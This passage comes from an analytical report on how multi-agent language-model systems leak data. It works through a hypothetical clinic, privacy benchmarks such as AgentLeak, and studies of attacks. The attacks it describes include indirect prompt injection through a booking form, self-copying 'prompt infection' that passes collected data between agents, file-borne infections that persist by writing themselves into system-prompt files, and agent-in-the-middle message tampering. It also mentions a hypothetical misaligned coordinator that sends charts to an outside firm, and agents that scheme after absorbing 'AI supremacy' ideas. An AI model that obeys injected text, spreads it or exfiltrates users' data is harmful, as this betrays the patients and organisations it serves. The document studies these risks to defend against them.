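# Compromised agents and role confusion as routes for stealing data from multi-agent language-model systems

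## How agents in a multi-agent system exchange data, roles and permissions

A multi-agent system is software in which several language-model agents share one job and exchange messages in ordinary prose. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, keeps a working record of the job so far and can call tools such as a database search or an email program. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) counts messages to other agents, alongside tool calls, among the ways an agent acts on its environment. Developers divide work this way because the parts can run at the same time and each agent gets a shorter, more focused input. The drawback is that agents exchange data as prose, so the contents of a reply are not fixed in advance. An agent that requests information about a patient from another agent receives a paragraph, whereas a conventional program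 that requests one field from a database receives only that field.

A hypothetical clinic runs its front desk with four agents. The coordinator, known in the field as an orchestrator, receives requests from the receptionist, divides each one among the other agents and combines their answers. The other three agents each do one kind of work.

| Agent | What it can reach | What it needs to book one visit |
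|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | No tools of its own, only the other agents' replies | Patient's name and email address, length of visit, agreed time |
| Records agent | Full charts: name, date of birth, contact details, diagnoses, medication, test results, insurance number | Enough to find the right chart |
| Scheduling agent | The doctors' calendar and the notes attached to it | Patient number, doctor, length of visit, range of dates |
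| Messaging agent | The clinic's email account, for sending only | Email address, time, place, how to prepare |

Anyone can fill in the clinic's public booking form, and whatever they type in its comment box goes into the calendar notes. But nobody outside the clinic can read the calendar, and the charts contain only what clinic staff have typed.

### What an agent reads

A model receives a context containing the developer's instructions, the request, the results of earlier tool calls and its own earlier output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this context as a single continuous stream of tokens (words and pieces of words). Role tags divide the stream into messages and label each message's type. In the notation of *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), every message has exactly one role. System messages contain instructions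 and tool descriptions, user messages contain outside input, assistant messages contain the model's earlier output, and tool messages contain the results of tool calls. Models that reason before answering have an additional tag for that reasoning.

The tags also rank messages by authority, an ordering researchers call the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, puts a set of fixed rules at the top, followed by system messages, the application developer's messages and the user's messages. Tool results, the model's own earlier messages and text quoted inside any message have no authority of their own, and the model should treat instructions in them as information. A higher-ranking message can give authority to lower-ranking content, as when a user asks a coding assistant for a new feature and expects it to follow the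 project's README file. In March 2026 OpenAI still placed this chain of command at the core of the document. Anthropic similarly uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions its Claude models should give weight to, mainly Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Models may not keep to these rankings, since Ye and colleagues found that they often judge who is speaking by how the text sounds.

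The application, never the model, attaches the tag. The tag therefore records how text arrived, not necessarily who first wrote it. If the scheduling agent copies a stranger's calendar note into its reply, the coordinator receives the note under the same tag as the rest of the reply.

"Role" has a second meaning in this field, and agents can mistake either kind of role. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the word for an agent's job in a team, such as planner, coder, reviewer or orchestrator. The records agent has the role of looking after charts, and its answers may reach the coordinator with the role of a tool result.

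### Where another agent's words go

OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the guide to a beta feature available with models up to GPT-6.2, describes how agents delegate work. A root agent creates a subagent with a first task and can then send it more information, assign it more work, wait for it or interrupt it. Subagents keep their own contexts, and the root agent decides how much of its conversation to copy to each one. When a subagent finishes, its answer goes directly to its parent.

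Because agents have separate contexts, a helper has only the information in its messages. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) prompts helpers to stay within the delegated task, report concrete findings and not assume that the lead agent shares their context. These instructions are sensible for getting work done, but they also encourage long messages. As a rule of thumb, *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests passing along the full history for conversations under ten turns, summaries for medium ones and retrieved excerpts for long sessions. This rule depends only on length, not on how sensitive the history is or who needs it.

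The reply then has to go somewhere in the receiving agent's context, and the usual formats have no good place for it, because their designers had in mind one person talking to one assistant. The *Model Spec* lists five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool) and none for another agent. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a study of how well models solve mazes together, spells out the difficulty. Several popular interfaces accept only one system message, at the start or outside the conversation altogether, so the system role cannot serve as a third party. Many also refuse several assistant messages in a row. That leaves a developer with three options:

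- Pass the other agent's messages off as the user's. The model may then become too agreeable, since its training taught it to please users.
- Fold the whole dialogue into one user message as a transcript, which is unlike the back-and-forth that models train on.
- Explain in the system message that the user is relaying for another agent, and put a prefix on each message to show who wrote it. The study took this course.

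Other research systems paste agents' responses directly into another agent's prompt. In *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026), an agent's user prompt contains the task followed by the earlier agents' responses between two bracketed markers. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) builds the user message from the question, any reference passages and the neighbouring agents' answers, with each answer preceded by an agent number. When an orchestrator calls another agent as if it were a tool, the reply comes back as a tool result instead.

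Under a hierarchy like OpenAI's, the way an application passes on an agent's reply affects how much authority the text has. An instruction inside the records agent's reply has no authority if the reply arrives as a tool result, but it has a user's authority if the application pastes the reply into a user message as plain text. Wrapping the pasted reply in quotation marks or a data format such as JSON would remove that authority. Putting a name and a colon in front of it would not, at least on a literal reading of the *Model Spec*.

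Newer interfaces have begun to give agents' messages a separate place in the conversation format. In its Multi-agent feature, OpenAI records each message between agents as a separate item with an author and a recipient, and tells the models to expect a header that names the sender. Agents from different companies can communicate through published protocols. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol, which connects agents to each other. Naming the sender is an improvement, but it doesn't establish what that sender is allowed to order others to do.

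### One appointment, message by message

The receptionist types a request to book Ines Marques a follow-up with Dr Tan next week and tell the patient when it is. The coordinator receives this as user text. It then asks the records agent what kind of visit is due and how to reach the patient. The records agent also receives that question as user text, because the coordinator is its user.

The records agent searches the chart and replies that the visit takes twenty minutes and that Ms Marques should not eat beforehand. It also gives her email address and adds, without being asked, that she has type 2 diabetes and takes an antidepressant. The coordinator receives all of this as a tool result and forwards everything to the scheduling agent with a request for a slot. The scheduling agent replies with a time, Tuesday at 10:40, and a note that somebody attached to that day through the public form.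 The coordinator then gives the messaging agent the email address, the time and the instruction about eating, and the messaging agent emails the patient.

The booking succeeded, but the scheduling agent received more data than it needed. Its minimum necessary information, the smallest set of data it needs for the task, was a patient number, a doctor, an appointment length and some dates. It also received a diagnosis and a prescription. This is exposure, which happens when sensitive data reaches an agent or store inside the system that has no need for it. Exfiltration is when the data reaches an unauthorised party outside the system. To get there, it has to pass through a sink, meaning any action by which data can leave, such as an email, a web request or a write to a table that the public can read. The clinic's only sink is the messaging agent's email. Ms Marques's own reminder properly goes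 through it, but a copy of her chart sent to a mistyped address would count as exfiltration, even if nobody meant to steal it.

Once the diagnosis is in the scheduling agent's context, anyone who can steer that agent may be able to obtain it, although such exposure often has no consequences.

Now suppose the chart is sent to an address that nobody at the clinic recognises. The outgoing mail looks the same whatever the cause. One possibility is a compromised agent, whose behaviour an attacker steers through its inputs, tools, weights or code. Here the easy way in is the booking form. An attacker types instructions into the comment box, and the scheduling agent reads them. This is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content that an agent reads while doing something else. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls that he coined "prompt injection"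 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

The coordinator could also be misaligned and act against its users' interests without any outsider steering it. For example, it might have come to prioritize full appointment books over everything else, and so send charts to an outside firm that fills cancelled slots. Or it could just be confused. If an old line in the chart asks staff to send results to the patient's former doctor, the coordinator might mistake it for part of today's request.

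OpenAI's *Model Spec* groups all of these under "misaligned goals", which covers misalignment proper, misunderstood tasks and models that a third party has misled. Somebody defending the clinic has to separate them, though the grouping seems reasonable for a document about model behaviour. Screening the booking notes may stop an attacker, but it won't stop a coordinator with bad aims of its own. The categories overlap because an injection often works by confusing the agent about who is speaking, which leaves the agent both compromised and confused.

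### Errors about roles

Role confusion, in the broad sense, is any error about roles, and it takes three forms that have rather little in common.

**Source confusion** occurs when a model treats text as if it came from a more trusted source than it did. For example, a coordinator reads a stranger's calendar note and acts on it as though the receptionist had typed it.

**Role abandonment** happens when an agent stops doing its assigned role and takes on its partner's. Suppose the records agent is supposed to refuse requests for more of a chart than the task requires. After several rounds with the coordinator, it stops refusing and starts planning the appointment itself.

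**Misplaced authority** occurs when an agent obeys a peer that has no right to give the instruction. For example, the scheduling agent replies to the coordinator with an instruction to have the full chart emailed, and the coordinator complies. The coordinator correctly identifies the sender but wrongly assumes that the scheduling agent has authority over charts, so better labelling of senders would not have helped.

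Authors use "role confusion" to mean different things. Ye and colleagues mean source confusion, in which untrusted text imitates a role and so inherits that role's authority. Their title also equates it with prompt injection, so the phrase can mean both a class of attack and the error that the attack exploits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns of confusion from badly designed roles, where "role" means an agent's job. Rates of "role confusion" in different papers may therefore measure unrelated things.

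### Borrowed permissions

In the theft of the chart, the messaging agent acted within its permissions, because the clinic allows it to send email. Programs were misused in this way long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to write there because it had permission, and the billing information was lost.

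Hardy could not blame the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until somebody added the licence. The compiler drew authority from both the customer who ran it and the licence, and it could not specify which one it was using. A component is called a confused deputy when someone induces it to use its legitimate permissions on behalf of a party who lacks them. The engineers first let programs switch between two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no such reference to give the compiler.

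The messaging agent is a deputy of this kind. The clinic gives it permission to send email, but the reason for a particular email may come from a stranger's note two agents away. It is arguably in a worse position than the compiler, because all the information it acts on arrives mixed together in one context.

Willison argues that an agent is at risk of leaking data if it combines access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could control, and a way to communicate outward. He points to exploits against Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's connector for agents and GitLab's Duo chatbot, all within a few weeks in 2025. The GitHub connector had all three properties by itself because it could read public issues, which anyone may file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that carried the private data out.

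Each of the clinic's agents passes this test on its own. The records agent has private data but reads only what staff typed and cannot send anything out. The scheduling agent reads strangers' notes, but its tools cannot reach charts or email. The messaging agent can send data out but has no access of its own to charts or the calendar. The coordinator has no tools at all. Yet a stranger's note can enter through the scheduling agent, and the coordinator can turn it into a request to the records agent, then pass the returned chart to the messaging agent to send. The clinic permits each of those steps. Chu makes the same point about agents in general, that harm comes from combining authorised actions and not from any single one. Willison's test therefore has to cover every agent that a message can reach. The coordinator deserves the closest look because its context holds both the stranger's note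 and the chart, and it can message the agent that sends data out.

The clinic is a favourable case because its designers gave each agent different tools. In OpenAI's Multi-agent feature, all agents in a tree have access to the same tools, so a single subagent may meet all three conditions. The *Model Spec* requires an agent that delegates to keep its subagents within the scope the user agreed to, but this restriction depends on the model complying.

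## What agents tell one another when nobody is attacking

No attacker was involved when the clinic's coordinator passed Ms Marques's diagnosis to the scheduling agent, and the booking went through. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) set out to measure how often such leaks happen. They had audited real healthcare workflows and found a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent, which anyone who checked only the confirmation would have missed.

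### Two standards for judging a message

To call a message a leak, we need a standard for what it should have contained. Data protection law has a principle called data minimisation, which says that an organisation should use and share only the personal data a task requires. Applied to agents, this means checking whether each message contains only the information its recipient needs, and the coordinator's request fails that test.

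In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends instead on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting where someone first shared it. As *Capable but Careless* (2026) summarises the theory, a flow can break those norms through the actor, the recipient, the type of content or the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is passed on (in confidence, for example).

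A disclosure can meet one standard and fail the other. Patients may well expect a clinic's front desk to know roughly why they are coming, so including a diagnosis in a booking request could fit the norms even though it is unnecessary. A fact can also be necessary for the task and still reach someone who has no right to it. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026), a benchmark for agents shared by several colleagues, therefore labels every fact by whether the task requires it and which users may see it.

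El Yagoubi and colleagues cite contextual integrity as their foundation, but what they test is minimisation, using a fixed list of permitted fields.

### How AgentLeak counts a leak

The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, with 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task, a private vault of sensitive fields and an allowed set of the fields the task requires. The median vault has 29 fields, of which 3 are allowed. Two experts from the relevant profession rated every field, and a field entered the allowed set only if both thought the task at least probably required it. Half the scenarios involve no attack. A quarter have a weak adversary, who plants text in material the agents read, and a quarter have a strong one, who controls a tool or an agent's role.

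The researchers identify seven channels through which a field can travel, though they did not examine all of them equally.

| Channel | Example from the clinic | How much they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The coordinator's confirmation to the receptionist | Every run |
| Messages between agents | The coordinator's request to the scheduling agent | Every run |
| Shared memory | A notes file that all the agents can read | Every run |
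| Tool inputs | The address and text that go to the email program | 100 scenarios per model |
| Logs | The stored record of each agent's reasoning | 100 scenarios per model |
| Tool outputs | Calendar entries that a search returns | Demonstration only |
| Saved files | A booking summary on disk | Demonstration only |

If *V* is the vault and *A* the allowed set, a leak occurs when there is some field *v* in *V* but not in *A*, and some channel *C*, for which

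sim(*v*, content of *C*) > *τ*

Here sim scores how closely the text in the channel conveys the field, and *τ* is a threshold the researchers set at 0.72. Their software first checks for marker strings planted in the vault, then for known formats such as card numbers. Finally, a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, judges whether the text reveals a field in different wording.

Suppose the coordinator writes to the scheduling agent that Ms Marques, who has type 2 diabetes and takes an antidepressant, needs twenty minutes with Dr Tan. The message leaks because it explicitly states her diagnosis, which is in the vault and outside the allowed set. Writing that she "is managing her blood sugar" would probably count as a leak too. The confirmation to the receptionist gives only the time, so the final output does not leak. The study records only whether each channel leaked, and one forbidden field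 is enough, so a run that reveals a single diagnosis counts the same as one that forwards the whole chart.

The paper is inconsistent about what agents may tell each other. Under its formal definition, a field can be allowed in messages but forbidden in saved files, while a table of definitions treats all vault data as unauthorised for internal sharing. Under the table's definition, even a patient's name in a request to book her appointment would count as a leak, which would inflate the internal leak rates.

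### Clean answers, leaky messages

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran the scenarios on five models, each time once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. After they excluded 21 failed runs, 4,979 paired traces (full records of runs) remained. Messages between agents leaked data in 68.8% of them, shared memory in 46.7% and final outputs in 27.2%. Single agents leaked data in their final outputs more often, at 43.2%. Splitting the work was associated with fewer leaks in final outputs, but it added channels that a single agent doesn't have. The researchers acknowledge that the coordinator's more structured prompt may explain the lower rate in final outputs, since they did not give single agents the same structure.

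In 41.7% of traces, an internal channel leaked but the final output was clean. The abstract describes this figure as the share of violations that an output check would miss, but it is a share of all traces. Only 68.9% of traces leaked anywhere, so an output check would have missed about three in five of the leaking traces, more than the abstract suggests.

| Model | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Clean output, internal leak |
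|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |

GPT-4o leaked much less than GPT-4o-mini in its answers to users, but about as often in its messages to other agents. The authors suspect that its safety training concentrated on text meant for users. They also conclude that the weakness lies in the architecture and not in particular models, which is hard to reconcile with leak rates ranging from 28% to 96% on the same architecture. Results also varied by field, with 62.4% of healthcare traces combining a clean output with an internal leak, compared with 24.6% of corporate traces.

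The paper reports that 82% of leaks were paraphrases, such as a message that mentions treatment for diabetes without giving the diagnostic code. That percentage is based on only 226 counted instances, although more than 3,400 traces leaked. In a separate test on 1,000 labelled passages, searching for markers and known formats found just 18% of the leaks, which is consistent with most leaks being paraphrases.

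The judge model is usable, though it missed 7.4% of leaks and raised false alarms on 4.8% of clean passages. An expert who reviewed 100 detected leaks confirmed 94. The paper calls its leak rates lower bounds because of the misses, but the false alarms inflate those rates.

### Filters at the exit and filters inside

The researchers compared defences on a smaller set of benign scenarios, chosen to be demanding. With no defence, final outputs leaked in 48% of these runs and internal channels in 31%. An output filter cut output leaks to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. LlamaGuard and PromptGuard, two screening models from Meta, cut output leaks to 6% and 8% respectively and barely changed internal leaks.

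This is expected, because a filter at the exit does not check the messages agents send each other. The result for privacy instructions is more informative, because the agents do receive those. Telling the agents to protect sensitive data reduced output leaks from 48% to 19%, but internal leaks only from 31% to 29%. The agents apparently followed the instruction when addressing a user but largely ignored it among themselves.

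The researchers then built an interceptor that masked forbidden fields in messages and memory before passing them on. Over 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where agents legitimately needed to share something. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, a ban on sharing any sensitive data between agents reduced task success to between 35% and 65%.

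AgentLeak's interceptor had a large advantage because it worked from the benchmark's own list of allowed fields. A clinic would have to write such a list for every kind of request, or have a model work out what each message should contain. Gupta and colleagues tried the second approach with PrivacyChecker, a filter that identifies the sender, recipient and subject of each piece of information and then judges whether it should pass. On teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that already had strong privacy instructions, it reduced the share of inappropriate facts appearing in messages from 17.6% to 13.2%, a far smaller improvement than the interceptor's. A different filter, which they told exactly what to remove or reword in each scenario, still let through 8.4%. Deciding what information is necessary seems to be the hard part.

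### A gap that attacks do not explain

El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGPT and MetaGPT, four toolkits that developers use to build agent teams. In benign scenarios with no defences, messages leaked in 28% to 35% of runs. The paper attributes the gap between these figures and the overall 68.8% to the attacks in the main experiment.

Its breakdown rules this out. In the main experiment, messages leaked in 69.3% of benign runs, 70.6% of runs with a weak adversary and 66.3% of runs with a strong one. The interceptor study provides a second check, because two-thirds of its scenarios included an attack and its undefended leak rate was still only 31.5%.

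Internal leakage was around 30% in the smaller experiments and around 69% in the main one, whether or not anyone was attacking, so something other than attacks must explain the difference. It could be the choice of scenarios, the way the test program assembled the messages or the detection settings, but the paper does not isolate which. The leakage plainly comes from ordinary operation, which strengthens one of the paper's claims. But the unexplained difference also means that 68.8% can't be taken as the rate to expect from a team of agents built with CrewAI. Even the finding that messages leak more than outputs depends on the scenarios, since outputs leaked more often (48% against 31%) in the set used to compare defences.

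The same problem affects the study's figures on attacks. Its taxonomy has 32 classes in six families:

- direct manipulation of an agent's instructions (6 classes)
- tampering with tools or with content that agents retrieve (6)
- attacks on memory (5)
- abuse of the trust between agents (8)
- attacks on an agent's reasoning (5)
- disguises that evade detection (2)

The paper reports success rates between 78.9% and 82.9% for the first four families, with abuse of trust the highest. It counts an attacked run as a success if a forbidden field appeared in any channel. A forbidden field also appeared in about 69% of benign runs, so most of these successes would probably have occurred without the attacker.

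### Exposure is not theft

The benchmark mostly counts exposure, whereas theft also requires a sink and somebody who can steer an agent. The 68.8% figure therefore describes how often sensitive data is exposed inside the system and cannot be converted into a probability of data loss.

Low exposure would not make a system safe either. An attacker who controls the clinic's coordinator can simply have it ask the records agent for a patient's chart, without relying on a diagnosis forwarded earlier. Unnecessary sharing mainly helps an attacker who has reached a less privileged agent or obtained stored messages and logs. The study also sampled tool inputs, which are closer to the point where data leaves the system. Agents passed unfiltered sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, though sending data to an approved tool is not theft.

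The authors anticipate this objection. They distinguish a breach of minimisation policy, an increase in risk and an actual loss of confidentiality, and say that they mainly measure the first and the conditions for the second. They reply that a breach of minimisation policy may be unlawful by itself. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary and to build that protection into their systems. The authors find similar duties in Quebec's Law 25 and in the "minimum necessary" standard of HIPAA, the United States law on health records. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether a message between two agents inside one organisation counts as a disclosure under such laws. The argument gives a hospital's lawyers good reason to care about internal messages, but it doesn't indicate how often anyone steals data.

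### Newer models share less, and still too much

By late 2026 the five models in AgentLeak were well behind the best available. The closest test of their successors is by Gupta and colleagues, who gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, workplace tasks such as assigning tickets and planning hospital discharges. None of the benchmark's 265 scenarios includes an attacker, and each can be solved correctly without revealing anything inappropriate. In one arrangement, each user has an agent and all messages pass through a coordinator. The researchers ran every scenario three times and counted an inappropriate fact as leaked if it appeared in any run.

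Under a strong privacy instruction, the share of inappropriate facts that agents in this arrangement leaked ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 57.9% (Kimi K2.5). GPT-6 Astra leaked 15.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 leaked 18.1%. Messages again leaked more than the final output. With GPT-5.6 Sol and no privacy instruction, 45.6% of inappropriate facts appeared in messages and 37.0% in the summary used for the final decision. The strong instruction lowered these to 17.6% and 8.3%, so instructions do affect the messages of newer models, unlike the messages in AgentLeak. But it also reduced the share of needed facts that the agents collected from 87.5% to 55.4%.

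How often agents shared private information depended heavily on the kind of fact. With GPT-5.6 Sol and a coordinator, agents never passed on personal details that had nothing to do with the task, but they passed on 22.5% of private details attached to a useful fact and 31.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. In the clinic, a model like this would probably leave out Ms Marques's antidepressant. It would be more likely to mention her diabetes, because that seems relevant to the instruction not to eat.

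In a ticket-assignment task with a single agent, placing a sensitivity warning beside each item reduced leakage only from 18.0% to 16.5%. Rewording the information to omit the private detail ("unavailable from ten to eleven" instead of an oncology appointment) reduced it to 4.9%.

When GPT-5.6 Sol agents could read from a shared memory, they sent fewer than half as many messages and leaked slightly less in them. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user's agents rose from 11.0% to 34.8%.

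It is less clear whether several agents leak more than one. In Gupta and colleagues' main comparison, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent under the strong instruction leaked 24.8% of inappropriate facts, while the coordinated team leaked 16.1%. In a later table covering 36 scenarios, the single agent leaked 6.5% and the team 17.6%. Gupta and colleagues do not reconcile these opposite results. Single agents can leak heavily. *Capable but Careless* tested fifteen agents that operate a computer for a user, with access to the user's inbox, calendar and notes, and found an average leakage of 67.9%.

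### How the unit changes the number

Some studies report far lower rates, largely because they measure something else. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between two agents across 4,410 pairings of people and tasks. Each agent held an invented person's memories, averaging 147 facts. The study used seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families and measured the share of inappropriate facts that the first agent revealed. Averages ranged from about 1% for Llama 3.1 8B to about 4% for the smallest Qwen3 models.

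A leak rate of 4% per fact may describe similar behaviour to AgentLeak's rate of 68.8% of runs. A median AgentLeak scenario has about 26 forbidden fields. If each had an independent 4% chance of leaking, about 65% of runs would contain at least one leak. This is only an illustration, because real leaks tend to cluster, since an agent that forwards a chart forwards all of it. Still, it suggests checking whether two privacy benchmarks use the same denominator before comparing their rates.

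Sharma and colleagues also found that models which shared more of the information a task required leaked more unnecessary information too. Llama 3.1 8B revealed about a quarter of the necessary facts, compared with roughly 40% for the small Qwen3 models, so it may leak less partly because it shares less overall. Some models leaked more in longer conversations. Leakage by a small Qwen3 reasoning model rose from about 1.6% after one turn to 4.9% after six, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 1%.

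How much an agent leaks also depends on whose agent it is dealing with. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) gave each simulated user a team of specialised agents for areas such as health, finance and social life. Without privacy guidance, the eight models tested leaked 40% to 67% of private items when a user's own agents worked together, and 14% to 29% when they dealt with another user's agents. The clinic is like the first case, because its agents all work for the same organisation and no message between them crosses an obvious boundary. Such a boundary does not always prevent leaks, though. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) paired an agent holding private information with one seeking it, and found that agents also disclosed the information to people who were not entitled to it.

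Leaks may also encourage further leaks. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) placed 2,533 agents running on GPT-5 and its two smaller versions in a simulated public forum for 25 simulated days, each with a private profile of its user. Private information appeared in 1.8% of replies. The rate was 12.8% for replies that followed a leaking one and 1.6% for those that followed a clean one. The paper interprets this as social contagion, but the topic of the thread could explain much of the difference. More than 16% of posts leaked in the section for introductions, compared with under 2% in sections about technical matters, so two leaks in a row may only mean that both agents were introducing themselves. A public forum is also very different from a team working on tasks delegated by a coordinator, and nobody has yet shown that one careless message inside such a team makes the next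 more likely.

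## How an agent comes to act against its users

Careless messages expose data inside a system, but somebody who wants to steal it usually needs an agent that acts against the people it works for. An attacker can infect an agent through something it reads, alter messages on their way to it, or run a hostile agent that it consults. An agent may also act against its users with no attacker involved. (Attackers can hide bad behaviour in a model's weights or supply malicious tools as well, which matters more for how data gets out.)

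The evidence varies widely in quality. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes between controlled demonstrations, weaknesses observed in released products, and confirmed incidents. Most work on agents infecting or deceiving one another consists of controlled demonstrations. One exception is a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, which had no outside attacker.

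### Infection by a document or a colleague

To infect an agent, an attacker has to control one piece of text that some agent will read, such as a comment on a clinic's booking form. The scheduling agent receives the comment as a tool result. If it repeats the comment's instructions in its reply, the coordinating agent receives them from another agent in the system, in the same message as the appointment time, and may pass them on again.

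*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested injections that spread from one agent to the next. The injected text told each agent to drop its own instructions and copy the whole text into its output. It also assigned tasks to agents with particular tools and carried along any data they collected. The tests used chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the first agent in each chain read an infected email, PDF or web page. Theft was the most complicated goal because it required three compromised agents: one to read the document, one to open a file of invented personal records and one to write code that would send the records out. A theft counted as successful once the last agent had written that code.

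They compared this injection with a simpler one that did not copy itself. When each agent saw only part of the message history, the simpler version rarely got past two agents, so it was nearly useless for theft. When all agents shared the full history, it was slightly better at theft than the self-copying version in longer chains of agents, probably because copying gave each agent an extra task it could fail. The self-copying version succeeded about 20% less often with partial histories than with shared ones, because the attack stopped if any agent failed to pass it on.

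GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the attacks better than GPT-4o, apparently because it was less able to follow the injected instructions. When self-copying attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the injection in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in only 9%. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often did nothing or made an error. Lee and Tiwari conclude that a stronger model is more dangerous once compromised, because it carries out the attacker's instructions accurately.

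The paper's other experiment simulated a town whose residents talked in random pairs. One compromised agent infected a population of ten within about five turns when the injection also manipulated the scores that decided which memories the agents recalled. Without that manipulation, the infection died out.

Both models are now long out of date, and some newer papers still use models of that age. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a six-agent system for analysing financial filings, whose system prompts told agents to reject unauthorised requests. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest rate among the three for each kind of attack. Instructions in tool results made an agent act outside its permitted scope in 43% of attempts, and instructions in messages between agents did so in 31%. The attacker is supposed to control only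 content, yet the most successful of the message attacks starts with an agent that is already compromised. It is unclear whether the 31% accounts for the step of compromising that agent. If it doesn't, the whole attack would succeed less often.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested newer models in a setting where infection should be harder. Each simulated user had a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants only read and wrote files that their users exchanged, and could not message each other. The researchers planted one poisoned file in each of 36 simulated workplaces and households, which had 3 to 12 assistants each, and ran each simulation twice per model. An assistant counted as infected if its memory retained the attacker's goal. In the table, the first hop is infection from the planted file, and the second is infection from a file that an infected assistant wrote.

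| Model | Assistants infected | Runs reaching a second hop | Runs reaching a fourth hop | Chance of infection on reading an infected file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 100% |

Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants also sent files to the attacker's server, which makes this the infection study closest to data theft. The figure is high partly because of the study's design. Assistants tended to garble the injection when they summarised it, so the researchers had them pass each new file through an outside service, which inserted a fresh copy. The same upload that spread the infection also handed over the file. This version works only if assistants can contact arbitrary servers. OpenClaw, the agent software in the study, allows that by default,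 but a list of approved hosts would block it and leave only the weaker version that relies on the assistants' memories.

The attack was expensive to develop because the researchers had to tune the injection separately for each model. GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 trial jobs. They stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost, when about a fifth of runs were reaching a second hop. They argue that better models make an attack more expensive but still possible, which is plausible, though their evidence is a single expensive success.

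Clearing an infected assistant's memory may not end an outbreak, because the infected files stay in circulation. In one run of a larger simulation with 30 assistants, a single file accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes another way for an infection to last. The infected agent saves the instructions that infected it in a file that its software loads into the system prompt at the start of every session. Text that came from a peer then has the authority of a system message.

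Attackers may not always have to write such injections by hand. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a report from OpenAI that self-copying injections emerged during adversarial training of its models and spread through email, files and Slack messages. OpenAI observed no effect outside simulated tool calls.

An infection can also carry a goal instead of a specific task. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), agents running on Gemini 3 Flash passed each other ideas such as AI supremacy, and pairs of agents that started out uninfected later schemed against others. Agents ran a command for making web requests, the step that matters most for theft, in only one of twenty trials.

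### Tampering on the link

An attacker can target a multi-agent system by altering messages in transit, without planting anything in what the agents read. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this an agent-in-the-middle attack. The attacker in the paper can read and change the messages sent to one victim agent, but cannot interfere with the agents themselves, their tools or any other connection. The attacker knows the team's task but not which models it uses or how the agents are connected.

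A second language model does the tampering. At each exchange *t* it produces a new instruction

*I*ₜ = *A*(*I*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ, *G*)

where *A* is the attacking model, *I*ₜ₋₁ its previous instruction, *M*ₜ the messages it has just intercepted and *G* the attacker's goal. It judges how far the last instruction got and adjusts the next one to suit the victim's role. The victim receives the instruction where it expects its colleagues' messages, and whatever it then writes goes out under its own name.

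The researchers tested this on GPT-4o agents connected in four ways, using two toolkits, AutoGen and Camel. They tried to change the answers to multiple-choice questions, insert an unwanted function into code, and make the team refuse its task. The table gives success rates for AutoGen. The code column uses HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and the other two columns use biology questions.

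| Connection between agents | Changed answers | Unwanted code | Refusals |
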